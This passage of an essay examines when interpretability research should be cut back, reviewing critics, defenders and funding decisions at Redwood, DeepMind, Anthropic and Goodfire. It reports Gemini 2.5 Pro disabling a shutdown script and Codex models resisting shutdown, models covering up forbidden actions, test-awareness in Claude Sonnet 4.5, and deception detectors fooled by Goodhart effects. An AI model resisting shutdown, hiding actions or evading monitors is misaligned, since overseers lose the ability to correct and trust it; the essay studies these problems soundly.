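- In 2021, researchers found a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to have a clear meaning. On a different dataset, the same neuron responded most strongly to quite different sentences.
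- In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The parts it identified did their job less well when the team slightly changed the format of the task.

Hendrycks and Hiscott call the returns from mechanistic interpretability "roughly nonexistent". They want the field to spend less on it and to plan on the assumption that it won't work out. They say that funding should follow the track record, but they don't say which result would justify restoring funding or how many more failures would justify ending it.

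As an alternative, they favor representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons instead of with individual neurons and circuits. A kill criterion also has to specify which methods count, because either side could claim the steering that Anthropic later used on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its own.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie took a different route in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). Nanda had published a list of 20 ways in which interpretability might reduce the risks of AI, and Segerie argued against most of them one at a time. The main targets were these:

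- *Predicting future systems.* Researchers usually notice a new behavior first and study its mechanism afterwards. They discovered models' sudden gain in copying ability by measuring performance, and interpretability only linked it to induction heads.
- *Detecting deception.* A model that has never had a chance to seize power need not be thinking about it, so there may be nothing in its activations to find. Segerie expected ordinary prompting to expose deception first.
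- *Listing every feature.* A feature for guns, like one for deception, is not dangerous in itself.
- *Reverse engineering.* Rewriting GPT-4 as readable code would take more than human intelligence, and the code itself could help people build more dangerous systems.
- *Learning from a model's internals.* When researchers probed the chess program AlphaZero, they looked only for concepts that people already knew.

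The objection about deception fits the case of Mythos 5, whose pre-release audits had included no similar situation. But the objection about AlphaZero looks weaker now, because Schut and colleagues reported later in 2023 that they had extracted new concepts from the program and taught them to strong players. Segerie has since become somewhat more optimistic, partly because SAEs worked better than expected.

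Segerie gives many reasons to doubt interpretability research but no rule for when to stop it, and says that some researchers should keep working on it. The complaint was that too many were doing so. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA, an AI safety training program, were on interpretability.

Segerie wrote in the post that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, it is probably better to do it without. This claim could serve as a test, since a single convincing counterexample on a realistic task would count against it. The best candidate so far is the auditing game that investigators won more often with natural language autoencoders, though those tools don't explain any mechanisms.

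### How much performance an explanation should account for

In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a written dialogue with Neel Nanda, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed judging an explanation by the proportion of a model's performance it accounts for. To measure this, researchers replace part of the model with something that does only what the explanation describes, then check how much of the performance remains.

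The Redwood researchers thought that an explanation would have to preserve about 99% of the performance of a model like GPT-4 to cover its important abilities. To see why, suppose (with invented numbers) that guessing words by their overall frequency gives a loss of 7.0, an older model has a loss of 2.1 and a newer one has a loss of 2.0. The older model achieves 4.9 of the newer model's 5.0 points of improvement, or 98%. An explanation that preserves 98% of the newer model's performance might therefore cover only what the older model could do too. If the newer model's new abilities make it dangerous, the explanation could miss all of them.

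Published explanations fell far short of this standard. According to the dialogue, the simple account of induction heads explains perhaps 10% to 20% of what those heads contribute. Nanda's best example was a head in GPT-2 that makes the model less likely to repeat a word. The explanation of this head accounted for 77% of its effect, and a more specific version of the explanation accounted for 30% to 40%.

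Nanda replied that a newer model may be much better in a few crucial places instead of slightly better everywhere, and that researchers could study those places. Replacing one part also disturbs the rest of the model, so some of the lost performance may come from that disturbance and not from a flaw in the explanation. But Nanda agreed that mechanistic interpretability would look notably less promising if 99% were really needed. Whether it is needed is therefore a crux, and most exchanges between critics and defenders have not produced one.

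A stricter version of the standard tests randomly chosen parts of the model, so that researchers can't choose the easy ones. They have to understand each part well enough to build a model that works as well as one trained with 90% of the original compute. The small model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed reached 12% by this measure, before anyone had replaced its pieces with explanations. For a model with a trillion parameters, an explanation a thousand times shorter than the model might still run to 200,000 pages.

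The dialogue also proposes projects whose success would impress the Redwood researchers:

- Explain why a chat model refuses requests, well enough to write innocent-looking prompts that it refuses.
- Train a model to behave oddly under an obscure condition, such as adopting a sad tone when a text contains incorrect code, and have others discover the condition from the model's internals.
- Choose a task that small models can't do, and find a circuit that preserves 80% of a large model's advantage on it.

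They thought strong results on refusals would probably be the best in the field by far. An outsider could score each project, but the dialogue includes no deadlines or consequences for failure. The Redwood researchers supported some continued funding, which they compared to industrial policy, where a government may subsidize a young industry that can't yet compete as long as someone eventually checks whether it can. The researchers were concerned about work that has neither a measure of usefulness that improves over time nor a clear argument for why it will become useful.

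They thought that even great success would have limited value for detecting deception. They doubted that evidence from mechanistic interpretability would ever lower their odds that a model is deceptive by more than a factor of ten. If someone starts with a 10% probability that a model is deceptive, a tenfold reduction in the odds lowers it to about 1.1%, which is a large reduction in risk but well short of a guarantee.

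### What would satisfy the defenders

Leo Gao defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), writing for himself and not for OpenAI's team. Gao compares full understanding to using a debugger. A programmer who adds print statements to a faulty program can learn a little from each run, but a debugger may show at once that several assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that understanding why a safety method works should help people predict whether it will keep working on future models.

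Gao thinks the field can measure its progress with causal scrubbing, or a successor, and with the test that replaces activations with values predicted from written explanations. Every existing method scores zero on the strongest versions of such tests that researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones for now. Progress would mean getting good scores on increasingly strong tests, until someone produces an interpretable GPT-1 (OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018) and then an interpretable GPT-2.

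A test on which everything scores zero can't distinguish a good year from a bad one. Weaker tests can, but a team that chooses among them after seeing the results will usually find one that improved. To turn Gao's proposal into a kill criterion, a laboratory would have to set the sequence of tests in advance, with a passing score and a date for each. Gao acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible, but doesn't say what evidence would show this.

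A commenter on the post argued that full understanding is unattainable because hidden structure elsewhere in the model could make any answer wrong. Nanda gives much the same reason for doubting that anyone can rule out a dangerous mechanism. The commenter still wanted the research to continue as part of a wider portfolio. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for mechanistic explanations of networks, reported in January 2026 that it had tried and failed to fully understand even a model with 432 parameters, compared with more than 100 million in GPT-1.

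Christopher Potts rejects most of the skeptical arguments. Critics complain that interpretability has not improved AI systems. Potts answers that the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for some language models, and that a method for visualizing image networks helped produce a record-setting classifier in 2013. These are fair examples of interpretability helping to build better models, but a laboratory that funds the work for safety needs evidence about safety.

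In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o began to flatter its users to an extreme degree. People noticed the problem from the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. Potts would have been convinced that advanced interpretability could help with safety if it had played a meaningful part in this case. The Sonnet 4.5 result came soon afterwards and partly meets this standard because steering exposed a fault in Anthropic's tests, though it didn't repair the model. A laboratory could adopt Potts's standard if it defined "meaningful", for example as a diagnosis that a second team using only black-box methods failed to reach in the same time.

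### Whether basic science should have deadlines

The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects to judging research by its expected impact at all. When Google DeepMind's team explained in December 2025 why it had turned to measurable tasks and time limits, Ngo replied that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how mechanics and evolution would change the world, especially before they had the theories. If they had considered only plans likely to have an impact within ten years, they might have chosen other work.

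Potts notes that researchers once dismissed neural networks as a dead end, and argues that a strict deadline in the 1990s would have ended work on the technology behind today's language models.

Both arguments draw on famous successes. Estimating how often patient research succeeds would also require counting the curious, talented people who spent decades on ideas that led nowhere, and few histories mention them. Another participant in the discussion with Ngo thought that the vast majority of progress comes from small, deliberate improvements. Whether or not that is right, exempting basic science from every deadline would protect projects that fail as well as those that succeed.

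The examples also support a narrower claim than Ngo's, that basic science can be exempt from deadlines for *usefulness* and still have deadlines for correct, surprising predictions. Nobody could foresee the uses of Newton's mechanics, but astronomers could soon check its predictions about planets and comets. For interpretability, suitable results might include recovering a circuit that others had hidden in a network, finding the same features in separate training runs, or predicting an unknown failure in a new model, none of which requires an explanation of how the work will make AI safe.

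Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warnings about AI, set a test in the Manifold prediction market *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*. The test is whether anyone will find a pattern inside a language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. A stored fact about the Eiffel Tower would not count, and neither would a standard statistical method, since researchers knew about such things before deep learning. Traders gave this a 26% chance in May 2026. The test requires a discovery rather than an application and has a firm date. Its weakness is that Yudkowsky alone decides what counts as unfamiliar.

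Other people have offered dates with even less detail about what would count as success. Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net* reports a prediction by Eric Ho of Goodfire that people will fully decode neural networks by 2028, but it doesn't define "fully". In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the center's executive director plans to spend six months pushing its agenda on mechanistic explanations. The end of that period would be a natural time for a review if ARC said what it expected to achieve by then.

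| Proposal | Observable result | Threshold | Date | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper's predictions | Ten achievements | None for the list as a whole | Anthropic's next SAE paper | None |
| Mowshowitz's market on Manifold | The same ten | Eight | May 26, 2025 | None |
| Hendrycks and Hiscott | The track record in general | None | None | Scale the research down |
| Segerie | A task that interpretability does best | None | None | Move researchers to other work |
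| Greenblatt and Shlegeris | Share of performance explained | About 99% | None | None |
| Gao | Scores on stricter tests, then an interpretable GPT-1 | None | None | None |
| Potts | Help with a real problem in a released model | A "meaningful" part | None | None |
| Yudkowsky's market on Manifold | A new kind of pattern | One | End of 2026 | None |

The consequence is the part most often missing from the proposed tests. Critics are only partly to blame, because they don't control laboratories' budgets. They can recommend a consequence, but only the laboratories can commit to one.

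### What a run of failures should do to a budget

How drastic the consequence should be depends on how strong the results are as evidence about the program's chances and on how valuable success would be. The numbers in the rest of this section are invented for illustration.

Suppose a laboratory starts with a 30% probability that its program will eventually yield useful audits. It then runs a series of tests, and all of them show no benefit. A program that will eventually succeed has a 20% chance of such a run, because early versions of good tools often fail. A program that will never succeed has a 70% chance. By Bayes' rule,

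P(useful audits, given the failures) = (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.06 / 0.55 ≈ 11%

Of 1,000 such programs, 300 would eventually succeed, and 60 of those would have the bad run first. Of the 700 that would never succeed, 490 would also have the bad run. So only 60 of the 550 programs with a bad run would eventually succeed.

The answer depends on how well the tests separate good programs from bad ones. If a program that will succeed had a 50% chance of the same failures, the probability of success would fall only to 23%. Supporters who say it is too early to expect results are in effect arguing for the 50% figure, and the fair way to settle the matter is to ask for their estimate before the tests begin. With the original figures, a second, independent run of failures would lower the probability of success from 11% to about 3%.

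An 11% chance can still be worth paying for. Suppose that useful audits would be worth $2 billion. If the approach can work at all, a full program costing $200 million has a 60% chance of making it work, and a small team costing $20 million has a 20% chance. The expected gain, after subtracting the cost, is then:

| Probability that the approach can work | Full program | Small team |
|---|---|---|
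| 30% (before the tests) | +$160 million | +$100 million |
| 11% (after one run of failures) | −$69 million | +$24 million |
| 3% (after two runs) | −$159 million | −$6 million |

The full program is the better choice when the probability is above 22.5%, and the small team is better between 5% and 22.5%. Neither is worth its cost below 5%. The laboratory could write these thresholds into its kill criterion, so that it would shrink the program after one run of failures and end it after a second.

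The result depends heavily on the estimated payoff. If useful audits were worth $20 billion, the full program would be worth its cost at any probability of success above 1.7%, and hardly any failure could stop it. People who believe that AI might cause a catastrophe can easily arrive at such figures, so the laboratory should fix its estimate before the results come in. It should also apply the same estimate to other safety research. A positive expected gain doesn't show that interpretability is the best use of the money, because better black-box audits might prevent the same harm.

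A program can also aim for a smaller but more likely payoff. According to Wiblin, Nanda's view of the field moved from "low chance of incredibly big deal" to "high chance of medium big deal". For example, a 5% chance of $2 billion is worth $100 million on average, while a 50% chance of $400 million is worth $200 million. If the odds and payoffs were like these, failures in pursuing full understanding would be a reason to move researchers to partial methods and keep most of them employed.

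A small team also makes it easier to recover from a wrong decision. Suppose the probability that the approach can work is 11%, and the team then gets a result that has a 50% chance of happening if the approach can work and a 5% chance if it can't. The probability rises to 55%, well above the level that justifies the full program. A kill criterion should therefore state which result would restore the funding as well as which would remove it.

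## Decisions that laboratories have taken

Redwood Research, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each moved researchers away from trying to explain models completely. Redwood and DeepMind did so after disappointing test results, while Anthropic first cites new uses for the research. A bad result lowers the chance that a program will succeed, whereas a new use makes the parts that already work more valuable but is little evidence about the rest.

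### Redwood's early exit

Redwood's decision was the first, and the one that followed most directly from a measurement. The GPT-2 circuit for sentences about Mary and John did well when researchers ran it alone but gave mediocre results under causal scrubbing. According to Buck Shlegeris, results like this led Redwood to leave the field within months.

A laboratory that had run only the first test might well have continued. Redwood designed the stricter test itself, so it is hard to argue that a hostile critic rigged it. But the evidence covered a few behaviors of small models, and Redwood's researchers proposed their standard of about 99% of performance in 2023, after the decision. In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo quotes Shlegeris as saying that he now spends most of his time on relatively cheap measures that AI companies could adopt to reduce risk.

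### Google DeepMind's cut to SAE research

Google DeepMind's team adopted SAEs hoping they would make any activation readable to a person, which would have made much of interpretability easier. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how well an SAE reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. By that measure the work went well. Researchers scaled SAEs up to frontier models without failures, and new designs lowered the reconstruction error.

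The team did not know how small the error had to be, or what a given error implied about what an SAE could do. In a talk in December 2025, Nanda said the team had "pretty mediocre metrics" and admitted to learning little in the first half of 2024.

The team then looked for uses for SAEs. It predicted that SAE probes would detect harmful requests in unfamiliar text better than ordinary probes, but they did worse. Smith and colleagues would have been encouraged even if SAEs had only come close to the ordinary probes, as long as they worked in a noticeably different way.

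The team found the result disheartening, but not enough to change direction. It was persuaded later, when other groups reported similar results on probing, steering and unlearning, and the few clear wins for SAEs came mostly from niche or contrived tasks. In March 2025, the team announced that it would give basic research on SAEs a lower priority. It reasoned that the field's large investment had made most sense when SAEs seemed likely to transform the rest of interpretability, which now looked unlikely. So the team had made a prediction before the experiment but had not decided what it would do if the prediction failed.

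The researchers moved to comparing models, studying models trained to deceive, and interpreting models that reason at length before answering. They said they might return to SAEs if an especially important and tractable research direction emerged, or if there were significant progress on the method's main faults. They were already encouraged by Matryoshka SAEs, a fairly small change to SAE training that seemed to reduce feature absorption substantially. Neither condition has a numerical threshold, so the same people who cut back the work would have to judge whether the field had met it. The team also kept SAEs as a tool, and Google DeepMind released a new collection of them, Gemma Scope 2, in December 2025.

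### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

That same month, the team announced a broader change. It had given up complete reverse engineering as its main aim and would work on whatever seemed most likely to help artificial general intelligence (AGI) turn out well. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work. The team says that, in a strictly technical sense, this change amounts to giving up.

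Part of its case is that progress has been disappointing. Dictionaries leave an error that shows no sign of going away. Models have backup components that take over when researchers disable others, which makes experimental results harder to interpret. Current models also act over many steps, using tools and choosing words partly at random, and most existing techniques can't handle this.

The team considers its strongest argument to be that the new approach already seems to work better. Its main example is the steering that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 less aware of being tested. A year earlier, the team would have predicted that SAEs would make such steering easier, but they did no better than a simple difference between activations. The team wants ambitious projects to be judged on the same practical tasks as any others, with no credit for a lower reconstruction error, but it doesn't ask everyone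 to stop reverse engineering.

### How the replacement procedure works

In the talk, Nanda described how researchers choose a project. They list what might help AGI go well and keep only the problems on the critical path. They then narrow these to problems where their skills give them an advantage over other researchers, and finally to those they can study on today's models.

Next they choose a final goal, which the team calls a North Star, and a proxy task that tracks progress toward it. A proxy task is suitable if success at it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the final goal. Reconstruction error is unsuitable because a researcher who lowered it by 10% wouldn't know what had become possible.

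One project that the team supervised, by Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, shows the sequence. Developers sometimes want to fine-tune a model on data that contains a misleading pattern they can't remove. For example, every training conversation might contain hints that it is a training exercise, and the model might learn to behave well only when they are present. The final goal was to control what a model learns from such data. The proxy task was to fine-tune a model on examples that all contained a misleading cue and, without changing the data, stop it from learning the cue. Several ideas failed before the researchers found that they could remove the activation directions for unwanted concepts during fine-tuning. They could tell from the proxy task which attempts had failed, but not how to solve the problem.

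The team then requires researchers to try the simplest methods first: prompting, reading the chain of thought, steering and probes. They develop something more complicated only if these fail. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of math problems, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, the model always complied, so they ended the investigation without examining any activations.

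This was quick, and it answered a question that could have led to months of work on circuits. But a prompt that fixes one model's behavior does not establish why another model behaves the same way. Another research group, Palisade, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. DeepMind's team suspects that models trained for coding treat the script as a puzzle to solve, but can't examine those models.

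The team gives projects that start from curiosity a time limit instead of a proxy task. It aims for a good indication within two weeks of whether a direction is working, and drops the direction if nothing promising has appeared. Every few days the researchers ask what they have found. At the end they look for a task that could confirm it, preferably with someone from outside the project. If they find no such task, they may set only one extension, with its own deadline. The team allows longer limits for work with slow experiments, such as designing new kinds of network. A researcher who drops one approach may try another on the same problem.

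These projects can choose their proxy task after the discovery. For instance, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason with the same model before that training. The two differed most at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to check its work. The researchers guessed that the earlier model could already backtrack but could not identify when to do it. They had the earlier model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The guess could have failed, so the experiment was a real test. But a researcher who may pick the test after seeing the data has more ways to succeed than one who must name it in advance, and a manager comparing projects should take that into account.

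### When a proxy stops tracking the goal

The team warns that its procedure is vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less informative once people optimize for it. Its example is a lie detector that responds only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". Such a detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark and still miss every lie from a model that plans its deception without writing it out. Researchers are supposed to keep looking for ways the proxy could diverge from the final goal, test their methods on different data, and replace the task when it is no longer useful. *Balancing rigor and utility*, a review that broadly endorses the new approach, describes this divergence as the one risk that affects every part of the approach.

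A proxy can also fail because future models differ from present ones. The team prefers problems that arise in real frontier models, and asks for stronger justification for work on toy models, GPT-2 or models with planted problems. A commenter argued for the opposite preference, because writing the start of a model's reply often reveals secrets today, but later models will probably recognize the trick. Researchers could teach a current model about the trick, then compare black-box and white-box methods on that model. Testing on an ordinary current model would make the black-box method look more effective than it is likely to be on later models.

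Some goals have no good proxy yet. Future models might reason in lists of numbers instead of words. The team considers detecting deception in such models extremely important, but would rather wait to work on this because it doesn't know what those models will look like.

### Whether the procedure selects for quick wins

Ngo objected that important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity. The team concedes that its time limits may sacrifice some breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much basic science to do. But it argues that interpretability already attracts more curiosity-driven research than it needs, because many researchers enjoy that work most. It therefore thinks the next researcher to join the field should be more pragmatic, even if some people should always follow their curiosity.

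How much a team loses by setting a short time limit on projects depends on what valuable but slow ideas look like in their first weeks. In an invented pool of 100 projects, 20 are quick ideas, each with a 60% chance of showing a useful sign in any two-week period, 10 are slow ideas with a 10% chance, and 70 are dead ends. One team drops a project after four weeks without a sign (two weeks plus an equal extension), and another does so after 26 weeks. Both teams move on once they see a sign, and they always have another project to start.

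| Per 1,000 weeks of work | Four-week limit | 26-week limit |
|---|---|---|
| Quick ideas found | 45 | 10 |
| Slow ideas found | 5 | 4 |
| Slow ideas found if they never show a sign in the first eight weeks | 0 | 3 |
| Projects started | 267 | 49 |

The team with the short limit abandons 81% of the slow ideas it tries, but it still finds slightly more of them because the patient team spends nearly 90% of its time on dead ends. This advantage disappears if slow ideas show nothing for two months. The team with the short limit also needs more than five times as many projects worth starting. The objection is therefore strongest in an area with few promising ideas that all take a long time to show anything.

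There is some evidence that such ideas exist. DeepMind's post describes, with Jack Lindsey's help, how his team of five at Anthropic works. The team explores a question freely and uses objective tasks mainly to confirm what it has found. One project began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The researchers worked for a month or two without a clear goal before they found that the main direction of variation in their data seemed to measure how much the model was acting as the Assistant. They arrived only then at a practical test, which was whether holding the model to that character would make it harder to jailbreak. DeepMind's standard limit could easily have ended the project before that point. The Sonnet 4.5 result also began as a question about what would happen if someone steered the model toward thinking it was in real use.

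DeepMind's researchers think Lindsey's team can work with looser rules because it has excellent judgment and is often among the first to study the internals of a new model, where there is plenty to find. This explanation is plausible, but DeepMind also has early access to its own new models.

### Whether it still measures understanding

*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. Research can improve a chosen metric without teaching anyone how the model works, or the reverse. The post argues that when a laboratory tries to reward both, the metric takes priority because it is easier to see. Researchers then have to compete on that metric with black-box methods, which don't require the extra work of analysing activations. The projects that survive are those that do better on the metric, whether or not they teach anyone how the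 model works.

The post's example is the natural language autoencoder, which it predicts will fail in the long run on both understanding and usefulness. That seems fair about understanding, since these tools don't identify mechanisms, but too strong about usefulness, since they helped investigators considerably in a hard auditing game.

In DeepMind's procedure, a proxy task can be a prediction about the model. If researchers believe that a single direction controls whether a model refuses requests, they can predict that removing it will make the model answer harmful requests. The team asks for predictions that someone outside interpretability could check. A claim that steering with a certain direction makes a model blackmail people more often is better evidence than a claim that an SAE entry is "causally meaningful".

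The rule about simple methods is harder to defend against this objection. The shutdown project stopped as soon as a prompt worked. That was sensible for a team that wanted to know whether Gemini was misbehaving on purpose, but finding out how models weigh conflicting instructions would have required further work. If every project stops at that point, a laboratory can collect many correct diagnoses and still be unable to predict the next failure. To guard against this, it could record whether each project's explanation correctly predicted the behavior of a model that was not used to develop the explanation.

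### Anthropic's change of priorities

Anthropic's team kept full decomposition as its main focus for longer. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey wrote that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the previous year, toward research likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Eighteen months from that date is June 2028.

Lindsey's case starts from new needs, the first of which is to monitor models that write down less of their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic therefore wants to develop, evaluate and use white-box monitors.

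The company also has more incidents to investigate, including the break-ins of 2026 and attempts by models to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators have to find the cause and explain it to the public, which often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" when it acted. Lindsey adds that developers need to predict how a training method will affect a model's alignment.

These are good reasons to want better tools, but weaker reasons to expect the tools to work, since Anthropic called its own white-box evidence on the break-ins inconclusive. Researchers could test directly whether the tools meet the need by giving Mythos 5.2 problems whose intermediate steps they know, keeping the ones it solves without writing those steps down, and measuring how often a white-box monitor recovers the steps. If the monitor's success rate did not fall as models wrote down fewer of their steps, the argument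 from declining monitorability would be much stronger.

Anthropic could also have cited failures as a reason for its change. Its own researchers had said that finding every feature with their methods was untenable, and their attribution graphs had given no satisfying insight on most prompts. DeepMind treated comparable findings as reasons to pivot. Citing new needs instead does less to discredit the older agenda, because such needs can make nearer-term work more urgent even if full decomposition would eventually succeed.

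The team is keeping some basic science on model cognition and on generalization, which is how what a model learns in training carries over to new situations. Part of this work describes models at levels of abstraction other than individual components and their interactions. The Assistant project is probably a fair example, since a character is a much larger unit than a feature. Anthropic also highlights a study of emotion concepts and their function in a language model. Such descriptions could be useful long before anyone has a list of features, but they need their own measures of progress, because neither reconstruction error nor the share of neurons explained would capture it.

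### Goodfire and OpenAI

While these laboratories cut back on full decomposition, investors funded Goodfire, a company that pursues it. Goodfire's *Announcing our $50M Series A* describes a round that Menlo Ventures led and Anthropic joined less than a year after the company's founding. In February 2026, B Capital led a $150 million round that valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

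Goodfire's funding is weak evidence about the safety program. The company told its first large group of investors that it would develop Ember, a platform that helps businesses understand and control their AI systems. The investors could profit from that even if nobody used interpretability to show that a model was safe. Goodfire's most striking research result, Cammarata's argument that neurons are already readable, probably didn't influence them, since it appeared eight months after the February round.

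Interpretability research seems to have influenced OpenAI. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. A deal made for that reason would be a bet on the share of a model's parts that people can explain, and would go against the view of neurons that Leo Gao of OpenAI had taken a year earlier.

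### Which yardsticks mattered

| Decision | What moved it | What the laboratory had stated beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood leaves interpretability | Mediocre scores under causal scrubbing | The test |
| DeepMind cuts SAE research (March 2025) | Losses to simpler methods, its own and other groups' | A prediction that SAE probes would do better on unfamiliar text |
| DeepMind turns to pragmatic work (December 2025) | Slow progress on full explanations, and success with simple methods | General hopes for SAEs |
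| Anthropic shifts its priorities (December 2026) | Models that write less of their reasoning down, and real incidents | A general promise in 2023 to change direction if other work looked better |

DeepMind used reconstruction error to guide its work for months, but the measure played almost no part in its decision to stop, except as an example of a bad measure. Comparisons with simpler methods had more influence, probably because doing worse than a simpler method is easy to interpret. Redwood and DeepMind each stated something in advance, which made the result harder to explain away. But neither had specified what score would lead to what cutback, so outsiders can't tell whether a slightly better result would have changed anything.

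Anthropic has set a more exact goal in another area, finding jailbreaks that defeat its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records a target set in February 2026. By January 1, 2027, an internal method was to do at least as well as all the participants in the company's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding such jailbreaks. Anthropic said it had moderate confidence of succeeding and promised a report comparing the two. It built an automated system, compared it with bounties run on its biological weapons safeguards between April and September, and declared the goal complete on October 6.

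That goal had an observable result, a threshold and a date, but no consequence for missing it. Amodei's 2027 goal for interpretability also has a date, but no measure of success as definite as the bug bounty.
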